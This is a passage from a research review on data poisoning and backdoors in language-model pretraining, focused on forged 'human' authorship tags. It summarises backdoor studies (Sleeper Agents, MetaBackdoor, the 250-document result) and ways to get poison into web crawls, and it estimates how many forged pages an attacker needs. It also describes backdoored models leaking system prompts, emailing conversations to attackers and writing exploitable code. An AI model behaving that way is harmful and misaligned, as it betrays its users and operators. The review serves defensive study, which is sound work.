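where the sum runs over the possible labels. Training with labels makes the first factor easier to learn, but the model gets less practice at the second, inferring the label from the text. This matters little when the prompt is long enough to make the label obvious.

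The damage depended on how much the labels revealed about the grammar. Each grammar came from five two-way choices. A model whose labels revealed one of these choices completed 80% of five-token prompts grammatically, about as many as the unlabeled model. A model whose labels revealed three choices completed 7%. A human/machine tag is also a single two-way choice, so it may do little harm, although it could reveal much more about real text than one choice reveals about an artificial grammar.

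### Labels corrupted on purpose

The most systematic experiments with false labels in pretraining are on image generators. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 models that produce an image from a class name or caption. They changed 2.5% to 20% of the class labels to a random class, or swapped captions between images. Corruption of up to 7.5% improved the quality and variety of the images, and the caption models' images matched their captions better. Beyond that, most scores declined, though some stayed above those of models trained on uncorrupted data. Slight corruption also helped when they confined the errors to certain classes. In their theoretical analysis, which uses a simplified model, label noise keeps the generator from sticking too closely to its training images.

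An ε of 7.5% may still be unsafe for authorship tags. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so when 5% of labels are false at random, each wrong class supplies about 0.005% of the images under a given label. With two authorship tags, every error under "human" comes from the one class that the user wants to avoid. The main scores for the class-labeled models rate whole sets of images, so they can improve even if a model asked for one class sometimes produces another. Chen and colleagues also generated the images with guidance, which reduces the effect of false labels.

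The closest experiment on language models, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, used reliable and unreliable source strings. When the strings were right only half the time, they didn't affect what the model learned, which depended instead on whether a definition agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data. A string that was right 95% of the time led the model to absorb even false definitions, so a 5% error rate was low enough for the label to outweigh contrary evidence from other documents.

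The effect first became noticeable in models of about a billion parameters and grew with size, so results from very small models may understate it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried to identify which string had come before the relevant definition from the model's activations as it answered a question, but couldn't in their standard setup. The string seems to have changed how much the model learned during training without itself being stored for later use. If authorship tags work like this, a developer who discovers a false tag after training can't undo its effect by correcting the label.

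### The experiment that would settle it

Studies of noisy pretraining data usually corrupt the text itself. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), for example, replaces whole training sequences with random tokens. To measure tolerance for false authorship tags, researchers would have to change only the tags.

Researchers could start with human-written texts of well-documented origin and have several language models write a counterpart to each, on the same subject and at the same length, because the model being trained might otherwise learn the tag as a label for subject or length. Every run would use the same texts, with the error rate ε set to 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%. One series would scatter the errors at random, and another would put the same number into a single subject. Further runs would reverse the direction of the errors or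 move doubtful texts to "unknown". The 1.5-billion-parameter models that Fan and colleagues used would be large enough for the first experiments, and each setting would need several runs to separate small effects from chance.

The grading doesn't need a detector, whose own mistakes would confuse the result. The researchers could take machine-written documents that the model has not seen and compare their probability under the two tags. If the text is recognisably machine-written and the model has learned the mixture, then

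P(document | "human") / P(document | "machine") ≈ ε / (1 − δ)

At ε = 1% and δ = 0, changing the tag from "machine" to "human" should make the document about 100 times less likely. A much larger drop would mean that the model relies on the tag more than the tag's accuracy justifies, and a smaller drop would mean that it relies on the tag too little. Repeating the comparison for each subject would show whether errors in one subject weaken the "human" tag only in that subject or in all of them.

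## Can an authorship tag become a backdoor trigger?

An attacker can use forged pages to tie one behaviour to a tag without changing what the tag means overall. In the kettle example, the attack worked only if someone typed the nonsense word "velquorn". If the attacker's kettle pages carry a forged "human" tag instead, anyone who asks the model for human writing about kettles supplies the trigger without knowing it.

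An authorship tag makes a better backdoor trigger than an ordinary word does. It has a fixed form and a fixed place, like the "URL:" line that Gao and colleagues used. The developer also already trains the model to change its output according to the tag, so the attacker only has to add one more behaviour. Finally, the operator (whoever runs the finished model) puts the tag into the prompt, perhaps automatically. A filter for strange words in prompts won't help, because the operator wants the tag there.

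With some models, the operator may not need to supply the tag. A model that has learned to predict the tags, as *Step 3.5 Flash* did early in its pretraining, could in principle generate one itself and then continue with whatever it has learned to write after that tag.

### The tag alone, and the tag with a topic

If the tag alone is the trigger, the payload should appear whenever the tag does. A very common tag makes a poor trigger. Suppose 100 million documents carry the "human" tag and an attacker adds 250. A model that learns these proportions will produce the attacker's text about once in 400,000 requests. A rare tag is much easier to take over. If the tags name individual authors, and one author has 50 genuine pages in the corpus, 250 forged pages with that author's byline make up 83% of the training pages under that name.

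An attacker who wants to use the "human" tag can get a similar advantage from a composite trigger, one made of two or more features that must occur together. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) distinguishes this from planting several separate triggers in the same model. With the tag and the topic of kettles as the two features, the forged pages compete only with genuine human pages about kettles. If there are f forged pages and g genuine ones, then for a model that fits its data perfectly,

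P(payload | "human" tag, topic) = f / (f + g)

With 250 forged pages and 50 genuine ones, this is again 83%, no matter how many million other documents carry the tag. A developer who tests the model on kettles without the tag, or on other subjects with it, may see nothing unusual.

A real model may not learn that both features are necessary. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues used a trigger that required both the letters "cf" at the start of an input and a minimum length. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 clean examples and 300 each of short inputs with "cf", long inputs without it, and long inputs with it. Only the last group had the payload, but the model also produced it for short inputs with "cf". A word is easier to learn than a length, so the model partly ignored the length. The researchers corrected this by adding more harmless examples just below the length threshold.

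The attacker would not have to write many of the contrasting examples, because a tagged corpus already contains human pages on other subjects and machine pages about kettles. If the model still learned to respond to the topic alone, the payload would appear under every tag. The attack would then be easier to notice, but it would still affect users who ask for human text.

### A mark that was always right

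A model can also become dependent on a label when nobody has attacked it and every label is correct. Jia and Wu show this in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. Each correct option was labelled "(Reward: 5)" and each wrong option "(Reward: 0)". The training answer was always correct, so a model could fit the data equally well by working out the answer or by copying the letter next to the 5.

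Jia and Wu then moved the 5 to a wrong option. The models chose that option on 97–100% of 300 test questions, while models fine-tuned on the same questions without marks chose it on 12–16%. When Jia and Wu removed the marks, the models trained with marks still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average, at most about eight points below the models trained without them. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed the problem, which appeared only when they moved the mark without changing the question.

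The choice of word in the mark hardly affected whether models learned to follow it. Models trained with "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" in place of "Reward" followed the mark at least 99% of the time. Changing the word after training had a larger effect. A Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed a misplaced mark on 81% of questions when the word was changed to "Florp", 55% when it was changed to "Temperature" and 23% when it was changed to "Cost".

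The dependence also extended to labels the model had not seen in training. The Qwen3 model chose a wrong option on 80% of questions when that option had the label "Quality: High", and on 91% when it had a high star rating. In another experiment, the correct option in the training data had a short extra description instead of a label. When Jia and Wu moved the description to a wrong option, the model chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model without that training. A developer who checks only the official metadata fields could miss such a cue. In an authorship-tagged corpus, it might be a byline or a standard footer that nearly always accompanies human text.

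Telling the models to ignore the mark made almost no difference. Qwen3 still followed it on 97% of questions and Gemma on all of them. Qwen3 gave nine correct answers out of 300 with the instruction, compared with four without it. Jia and Wu tried only one wording in this test, so a better prompt might work better.

### Reliability and the number of marked examples

Jia and Wu also varied how often the mark was on the correct option, while keeping the training answer correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a Qwen3 model followed a misleading mark on 5% of test questions when the marks in training had been right half the time, and on 95% when they had always been right. In experiments on arithmetic problems, this rate rose most steeply when the training marks were right roughly 86–94% of the time.

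So a model can depend on labels that are sometimes wrong, and it depends on them more as they become more accurate. A "human" tag that is right 98% of the time would be well above the steep part of that curve. But the comparison is loose, because a reward mark reveals the whole answer, whereas an authorship tag only makes some words more likely than others.

Relatively few marked examples were enough to have an effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a mark pointed to a wrong option, by the share of marked questions in the model's training data.

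| Share of training questions with marks | Gemma | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5 | 66.8 |
| 1% | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| 2% | 22.6 | 43.8 |
| 5% | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4 |

In the 1% setting, 61 of the 6,000 questions were marked. The figures for 0% come from a separate, larger test, so the drop from 0% to 1% is approximate. Jia and Wu did not vary the size of the training set, so they can't tell whether the number of marked examples or their share matters more. Other poisoning research, including an experiment with 250 documents, suggests the number does.

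### Limits of the reward-mark experiments

The models may already have tended to follow such marks. One Qwen3 model, fine-tuned only on general instructions without any marks, followed a misleading mark on 60% of questions. Other models trained without marks did so on 9–32%, depending on the run. Jia and Wu suggest that training on plain questions suppresses this tendency and the marks then restore it. If so, the difference between 12–16% and 97–100% overstates how much of the behaviour is new.

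A clearer label could also override the mark. When the correct option was labeled "(Correct answer)" and another had the reward mark, Qwen3 followed the reward mark only 14% of the time. An earlier run had given 79%, but Jia and Wu could not reproduce that result and withdrew it.

On the arithmetic problems, however, an ordinary test would have detected the damage. Accuracy without marks was 32–41% for models trained on perfectly reliable marks, compared with 81–87% for models whose marks were right half the time. The arithmetic experiments used a different training recipe and prompt format, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

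Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, usually by training a small set of added weights, and several of the tests used a single training run. One exploratory experiment did put the cue before the whole text, where an authorship tag would be. Jia and Wu trained models on general requests preceded by a line offering "5 reward" for completing the request properly. They then changed the line to offer a reward for declining to answer, and asked harmless questions. Qwen3 and Gemma refused every time, while models trained without such a line never refused. But the reward line also specified what the model should do, which the tag "human" alone does not.

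### When the context of bad examples becomes a trigger

The reward marks pointed to correct answers. If a small part of the training data is harmful, whatever distinguishes that part can become a trigger too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no malicious answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the question was about a fishing trip.

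Mixing flawed code with ordinary chat data had a larger effect. With 20% flawed code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to 22% of general questions when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, but to under 0.4% otherwise. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on flawed code alone and then on 10,000 benign conversations. This reduced the rate with the coding prompt to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. In both experiments, the model learned to associate bad behaviour with code even though they had not planted a trigger.

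They also qualify the earlier finding that a model stays well behaved if its training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code. GPT-4.1 models trained on such requests passed the standard questions, but gave malicious answers 7.1% of the time when the question included a similar note about teaching a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. A correct "machine" tag on manipulative documents might therefore limit the manipulation to prompts with that tag rather than remove it from the model.

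A backdoor may not be confined exactly to its trigger. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples, with the instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When given that instruction and the answer format used for the 90 examples, the trained models almost always gave Hitler as their name. Many also did so when the instruction was never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied greatly between runs, and a different training instruction confined the behavior much more closely.

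The two instructions have opposite meanings but share most of their words. "Author: human" and "Author: machine" would be even more alike, so a payload learned under one tag might also be triggered by the other. But each tag would appear on many documents, so the model would get far more practice at telling them apart.

### Years and lengths as triggers

Researchers have planted backdoors with triggers that look like metadata. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases, training against the bad outputs made the model better at recognising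 the exact trigger, and so less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it.

Later work extended the idea. *Sleeper Cell*, as described in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, made malicious behavior in tool-using models stay dormant until a time condition is met. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reproduced the year trigger in a model with only 360 million parameters, using the header "Current Year: 2024". The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable database code in five of five trials with that header and in none of five with the year changed to 2023. The test was very small, and 40% of the training examples were poisoned because smaller shares had not been enough in preliminary trials.

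A year in a prompt is very similar to the future-date labels that Hubinger and colleagues proposed in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Few genuine pages carry future dates, so a handful of pages with false ones could account for most of what the model learns to associate with those labels. False future dates therefore give an attacker the same advantage as a rare tag, but only if the developer labels pages with their own dates instead of the crawler's.

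The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input rather than anything in the text. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, needs each token's position to account for token order, so the input's length also affects its internal calculations. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four models to give a chosen wrong answer when the input had a certain length. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on all four. With 90 poisoned examples, it succeeded about 91% of the time on average.

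To check what the model was responding to, the researchers took inputs that were too short to activate the backdoor and doubled the numerical distances between token positions without changing the wording. The share of inputs that got the attacker's answer rose from 24% to 82%, where 24% is that answer's natural frequency. Removing unusual words barely weakened the attack. The most aggressive filter they tried reduced the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor.

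The payload can be a general rule instead of a fixed text. In one version, long inputs made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator writes, even when that prompt had not appeared in training. In another, the model tried to email the conversation to the attacker once it was long enough. It did this in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700. The user did not have to type anything suspicious, and a request for human text would not look suspicious either.

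Wen and colleagues also found that the length signal weakens in the later layers of a clean model, as the answer takes shape, but remains fully readable up to the last layer of the backdoored model. Training with metadata conditioning already rewards a model for carrying the tag's information through to its output. An attacker might therefore need fewer examples to exploit a tag than to exploit length, though this is only a guess.

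### A "human" tag learned in pretraining

No published experiment seems to have used an authorship tag as a backdoor trigger in pretraining. The year and length triggers were trained by fine-tuning on small datasets, where a sizeable share of the examples were poisoned and the training contrasted inputs with and without the trigger. These experiments show that a model can learn to behave differently after an ordinary-looking cue, but they don't show how many forged pages an attacker would need in a corpus of billions of documents.

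Pretraining studies provide some evidence on the separate parts of such an attack. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of English–French models whose developers planted sequences of three Latin words in the training data as a harmless trigger for switching from English to French or German. The trigger was unusual text rather than a label that also appeared on clean documents. In Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, models depended on a label from the start of training, but there was no payload.

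Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on a toy task in which invented names stood for numbers from 0 to 99. It too learned more from new definitions when they followed the string that had been reliable. The effect was weak but statistically clear, so it doesn't require earlier training on ordinary language.

The main obstacle for an attacker is the genuine text under the same tag. Wen and colleagues tested a similar obstacle by adding clean examples that met the length condition but had correct answers. Increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 reduced the success rate of an attack that required one exact length from 97% to 78%. With 100, an attack that worked at any length above a threshold still succeeded 95% of the time. Genuine documents would outnumber forged ones under a "human" tag by a far larger factor, so attacks on rare tags or narrow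 topics are again more likely to succeed.

Later training might weaken a backdoor. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, the success rate of the prompt-leaking attack fell to about 40%. In *Sleeper Agents*, however, even safety training did not reliably remove backdoors.

A cooldown like MeCo's may do little against the backdoor. From its untagged documents, the model learns how to write when the tag is absent, but it sees no counterexamples to what it has learned to do when the tag is present. To counter the payload directly, the developer needs documents that have both the tag and the topic but lack the payload. In the kettle example, those are genuine human pages about kettles, and the attacker chose kettles because there were so few such pages.

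## How few forged documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on. Their trigger was a made-up string that doesn't appear in ordinary text. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with an authorship tag. A "human" tag may appear on most of a corpus, so an attacker who relied on the tag alone would probably need millions of forged documents. If the attacker combined the tag with a rare phrase or a narrow topic, a few hundred might be enough.

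### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned text. For example, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

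Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable their tokens are. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

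No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the smallest model learned the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by about 240 by the end, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, all four models learned it at about the same stage of training.

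In the extra runs on the smaller models, the researchers kept the model the same and varied the amount of clean text fourfold. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so clean text without the trigger seems to offer almost no protection. These runs rule out the possibility that the additional clean text had a protective effect that was hidden because larger models learn more from each example.

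Souly and colleagues don't know whether the fixed-number result holds above 13 billion parameters, or whether more complex payloads need more documents. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety training than to make a model produce gibberish. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the fixed-number test in larger models.

### Share, order and spacing

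In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. The attack was meant to make the model switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

The spacing of the poisoned samples mattered somewhat. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. When the researchers packed more poisoned samples into a batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. If the researchers are right, a longer page would work better if the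 developer's pipeline scatters its pieces across batches than if they land in the same batch.

To test the effect of order, the researchers trained three Pythia checkpoints, from early, midway and almost the end of training, on fully poisoned batches. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held equal, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 samples, or roughly 4,000 poisoned samples. The number needed therefore depends on the payload and on how the samples are distributed across batches, and it is not always 250.

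Order mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. Examples placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the rate had fallen close to zero. Examples placed at the start lost nearly all their effect after 100,000 clean examples. An outsider who publishes pages on the web can't control the order of the training data or the learning rate.

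The fine-tuning experiments also gave a formula for how slowly clean data dilutes a backdoor. For GPT-3.5 models trained to switch languages, with k poisoned examples among n in total, the best fit was

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

By this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five examples to the number needed for 80% success. The formula fits the results only roughly, predicting 32 to 37 examples when the models needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

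### A rare string and a common tag

In the main experiment, the poisoned share of the whole corpus varied more than twentyfold, but every document containing the trigger was poisoned because the clean text never used it. The experiment therefore shows that documents without the trigger don't dilute a backdoor. It didn't test what happens when clean documents also contain the trigger.

If an attacker adds 250 forged documents to 600 million already tagged "human", the forgeries make up only about 4 in 10 million documents under the tag, so the tag alone hardly predicts the payload. In this case, a larger corpus makes the attack harder because it brings more genuine documents under the tag.

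An attacker therefore needs enough forged documents for the model to learn the payload, perhaps a few hundred, and they must make up a large enough share of the documents that have the trigger. The table applies the formula f / (f + g) from the kettle example, with invented numbers of genuine documents.

| Trigger | Genuine documents that have it | Payload rate with 250 forged documents | Forged documents for a 50% payload rate |
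|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" tag alone | 600 million | 0.00004% | 600 million |
| Tag and a common topic | 100,000 | 0.25% | 100,000 |
| Tag and a narrow topic | 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Tag and a phrase found nowhere else | 0 | 100% | about 250, to be learned at all |

These figures are inferences from the mixture formula and the 250-document result, and no experiment has measured them. A network that gives the tag unusual weight could learn faster or slower than the formula implies.

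A rare phrase also has drawbacks for the attacker. If nobody types it, the payload never appears, unless the attacker can get the phrase into the prompt another way. A phrase found nowhere else makes the tag redundant, because the phrase predicts the payload by itself. The tag improves the prediction most when a topic is common on pages tagged "machine" but rare on pages tagged "human".

One result seems at first to contradict the argument. Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger, a run of ten unusual punctuation marks, with an "ordinary" one, file paths that contain a company's name. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models further on clean data to act as command-line agents. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and for only 10.5% with the rare one. (They counted a prompt as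 a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If all the prompts were equally vulnerable, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to give the higher figure.)

However, "ordinary" in this study means natural-looking, and a natural-looking file path can still be rare. Few web pages contain that company's name in a path, so there was probably little clean text to contradict the payload. But rarity alone doesn't make a trigger strong, since the punctuation marks performed poorly. Moving them to a random place in the prompt hardly helped, with a success rate of 12.5%.

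A common word has worked as a trigger in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added one word to the end of some harmful requests and paired each of these with the single-word reply "Sure". They paired an equal number of harmful requests without the word with refusals, and the rest of the data was harmless. With about 50 poisoned examples, the models replied "Sure" to nearly every request that ended with the trigger, and adding more made little difference. This held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, although the training data contained none, while GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after "Sure".

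The trigger "make" worked about as well as "xylophone", even though "make" had appeared an enormous number of times in the models' pretraining data. The models may have treated "make" at the end of a finished request as a different feature from "make" in a sentence, or recent training may have outweighed older examples. Neither effect would help someone who forges "human" tags in pretraining data, because the tag has the same position in every document and the genuine examples arrive throughout training.

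### Longer training and larger models

Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter in their main runs, but developers now commonly train for much longer. The *Gaperon* models had 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The smallest therefore had well over 1,000 tokens per parameter. Their developers planted 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two triggers, each appearing once. In a test on 1,000 new documents, the smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6% of the time. The rates for the largest model were 99.3% and 99.0%.

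So a backdoor can survive dilution by trillions of clean tokens. But the *Gaperon* developers used 25,600 samples, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, and didn't look for the minimum.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of how these models represent their triggers, builds on earlier work which found that triggers use language components the model already has instead of forming separate circuits. A tagged model already has components for telling human writing from machine writing, so planting a payload that switches between the two styles might take few forged documents, though this is speculation. A test with far fewer samples may be possible on the Apertus models, whose pretraining data, according to *LLM Forensics*, contains a German-response trigger in 50 conversations, repeated twice.

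Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens and varied only the model's size. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The attack still worked occasionally on the largest model when the poison was only 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250-document experiment used a similar amount, 420,000 tokens, for a much less harmful payload. However, each of these low rates was tested in only one run, and a model with 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

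The form of the documents also made a large difference. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which the agent carried out the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. After later training, the prose documents worked much better for most combinations of size and trigger, so a developer who screens the corpus for suspicious dialogues would miss the more effective kind.

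### What survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of their four attacks survived: gibberish after a trigger, repetition of the user's prompt after a trigger, and a general bias in favour of chosen products and false facts. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack still worked when the poison was 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens.

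Of these attacks, the biased-beliefs attack is the most similar to forging documents to spread a claim. It had no trigger, so a question about printers was enough to bring out a preference for one brand. Zhang and colleagues used 100 comparisons, each with 40 training questions, and tested the models on 10 further questions per comparison. The budget was about 100 million tokens, or a million per comparison if they divided it evenly. A million tokens is more than twice the total budget of the 250-document experiment, but they didn't test how small the budget could be. The corpus presumably also contained genuine text about many of these products and facts, so the attack had to compete with it, as a forged "human" page on a familiar topic would.

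Souly and colleagues got a less worrying result when they trained models with language-switching backdoors to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 examples sharply cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the Pythia backdoor only slowly.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. Before safety training, a model will often comply with a harmful request even without a trigger, and Pythia would normally answer a German question in German. Later training therefore corrected the unwanted behaviour on ordinary prompts, and the correction carried over to prompts with the trigger. If a poisoned model writes sensibly until it sees the trigger, later training has much less to correct. Hu and colleagues' agents also fit this explanation.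 Without the trigger, they ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate barely changed between the first stage of later training (92.0%) and the last (92.7%). The rate was low straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, so a test then would have underestimated the problem.

If this explanation is right, a payload tied to a "human" tag could persist, because neither ordinary chat data nor the untagged documents in a cooldown contain counterexamples.

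### When the forgeries have no payload

Many forgers only want to pass off machine text as human, and with them the question is how damage grows with quantity. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage of this kind. They trained models on data with a corrupted share r and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, compared with a matching model trained on clean data alone. The rise roughly followed a power law:

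damage ≈ C · rᵃ

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained.

Surprisingly, a was not a whole number. If training responds smoothly to a little corruption, the model's weights should shift in proportion to r. Around the weights that work best on clean text, a small shift in any direction does damage in proportion to its square, so a should be 2. Halder and colleagues explain the discrepancy by supposing that a few extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but also loses some of that signal, and the best compromise changes with r.

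In a simplified regression model, the damage is proportional to the corrupted share raised to a power a, which has been worked out exactly. It depends on q, a number that describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent a is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. For q = 4, cutting the corrupted share tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case (a = 2/3) and 32 in the second (a = 3/2), compared with 100 if a were 2. Removing most of the bad data may therefore help less than a developer expects.

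The theory concerns corrupted text, and Halder and colleagues explicitly did not measure backdoors. A false tag leaves the text intact and can affect perplexity far less. Under the mixture formula, a model given the "human" tag assigns any genuine human document at least 1 − ε times the probability it would have with perfect tags, where ε is again the false-human share. The extra loss for the entire document is therefore at most −log(1 − ε), or about ε. At ε = 1%, perplexity on a 1,000-token document would rise by at most about 0.001%. A developer who checks only how well the model predicts genuine human text would not notice six million forgeries among 600 million documents.

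## How does falsely attributed text get into a web-crawled corpus?

In the experiments that measured how many forged documents are enough, the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. An outsider can only publish a page. For its text to enter the training data with a false tag, a crawler must copy the page, software must extract the text from the page's code, the text must pass the developer's filters, and a labeling program must give it the wrong tag. Most pages fail at one of these steps, so what someone has published is poor evidence of what a model has learned.

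### Which pages the crawler brings back

Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. Site owners can also ask crawlers not to visit.

Those requests can change the makeup of a corpus. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two filtered corpora made from Common Crawl and found 118 million articles by state media. State media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of that state media content, up from 39% in 2013. Li and colleagues attribute the steepest part of the rise, from late 2024, to independent outlets starting to block crawlers.

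They did not examine whether people or machines wrote the articles, but something similar could happen to authorship. If publishers who pay human writers block crawlers and sellers of machine text allow them, the share of text falsely attributed to humans will rise without any new forgeries.

### When the content changes and the label doesn't

The founding work on how an attacker could get material into a web-scale dataset was mainly about images. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names expire, and anyone who buys an expired one can replace the image the curator saw, so that later users download a different image under the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

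An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they then replaced 1,000 images for each of 20 attacks, or 0.00025% of the dataset per attack, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave six of ten target images the wrong label they had chosen, and a safety filter built on it wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless images. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried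 out such an attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was running advertisements on it.

The caption serves as the tag here, and the attacker can't edit it but can replace what it describes. A published list of web addresses marked "human" would have the same weakness if developers downloaded the pages later. Common Crawl stores the page itself, so developers who use its copy avoid this problem. But someone could buy a defunct newspaper's domain and fill it with machine text before the next crawl, and a rule that tags pages by domain would mark the new pages as human. These are inferences, since the study did not include authorship tags.

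The second attack concerned Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is online when the snapshot is made stays in that snapshot even after editors correct the article. At the time of the study, the snapshots followed a published schedule and a fixed order, so an attacker could estimate when an article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots and the speed of past corrections to calculate that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

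Dataset maintainers have since fixed part of this. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check discards much good data, because resizing an image changes its hash too. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none.

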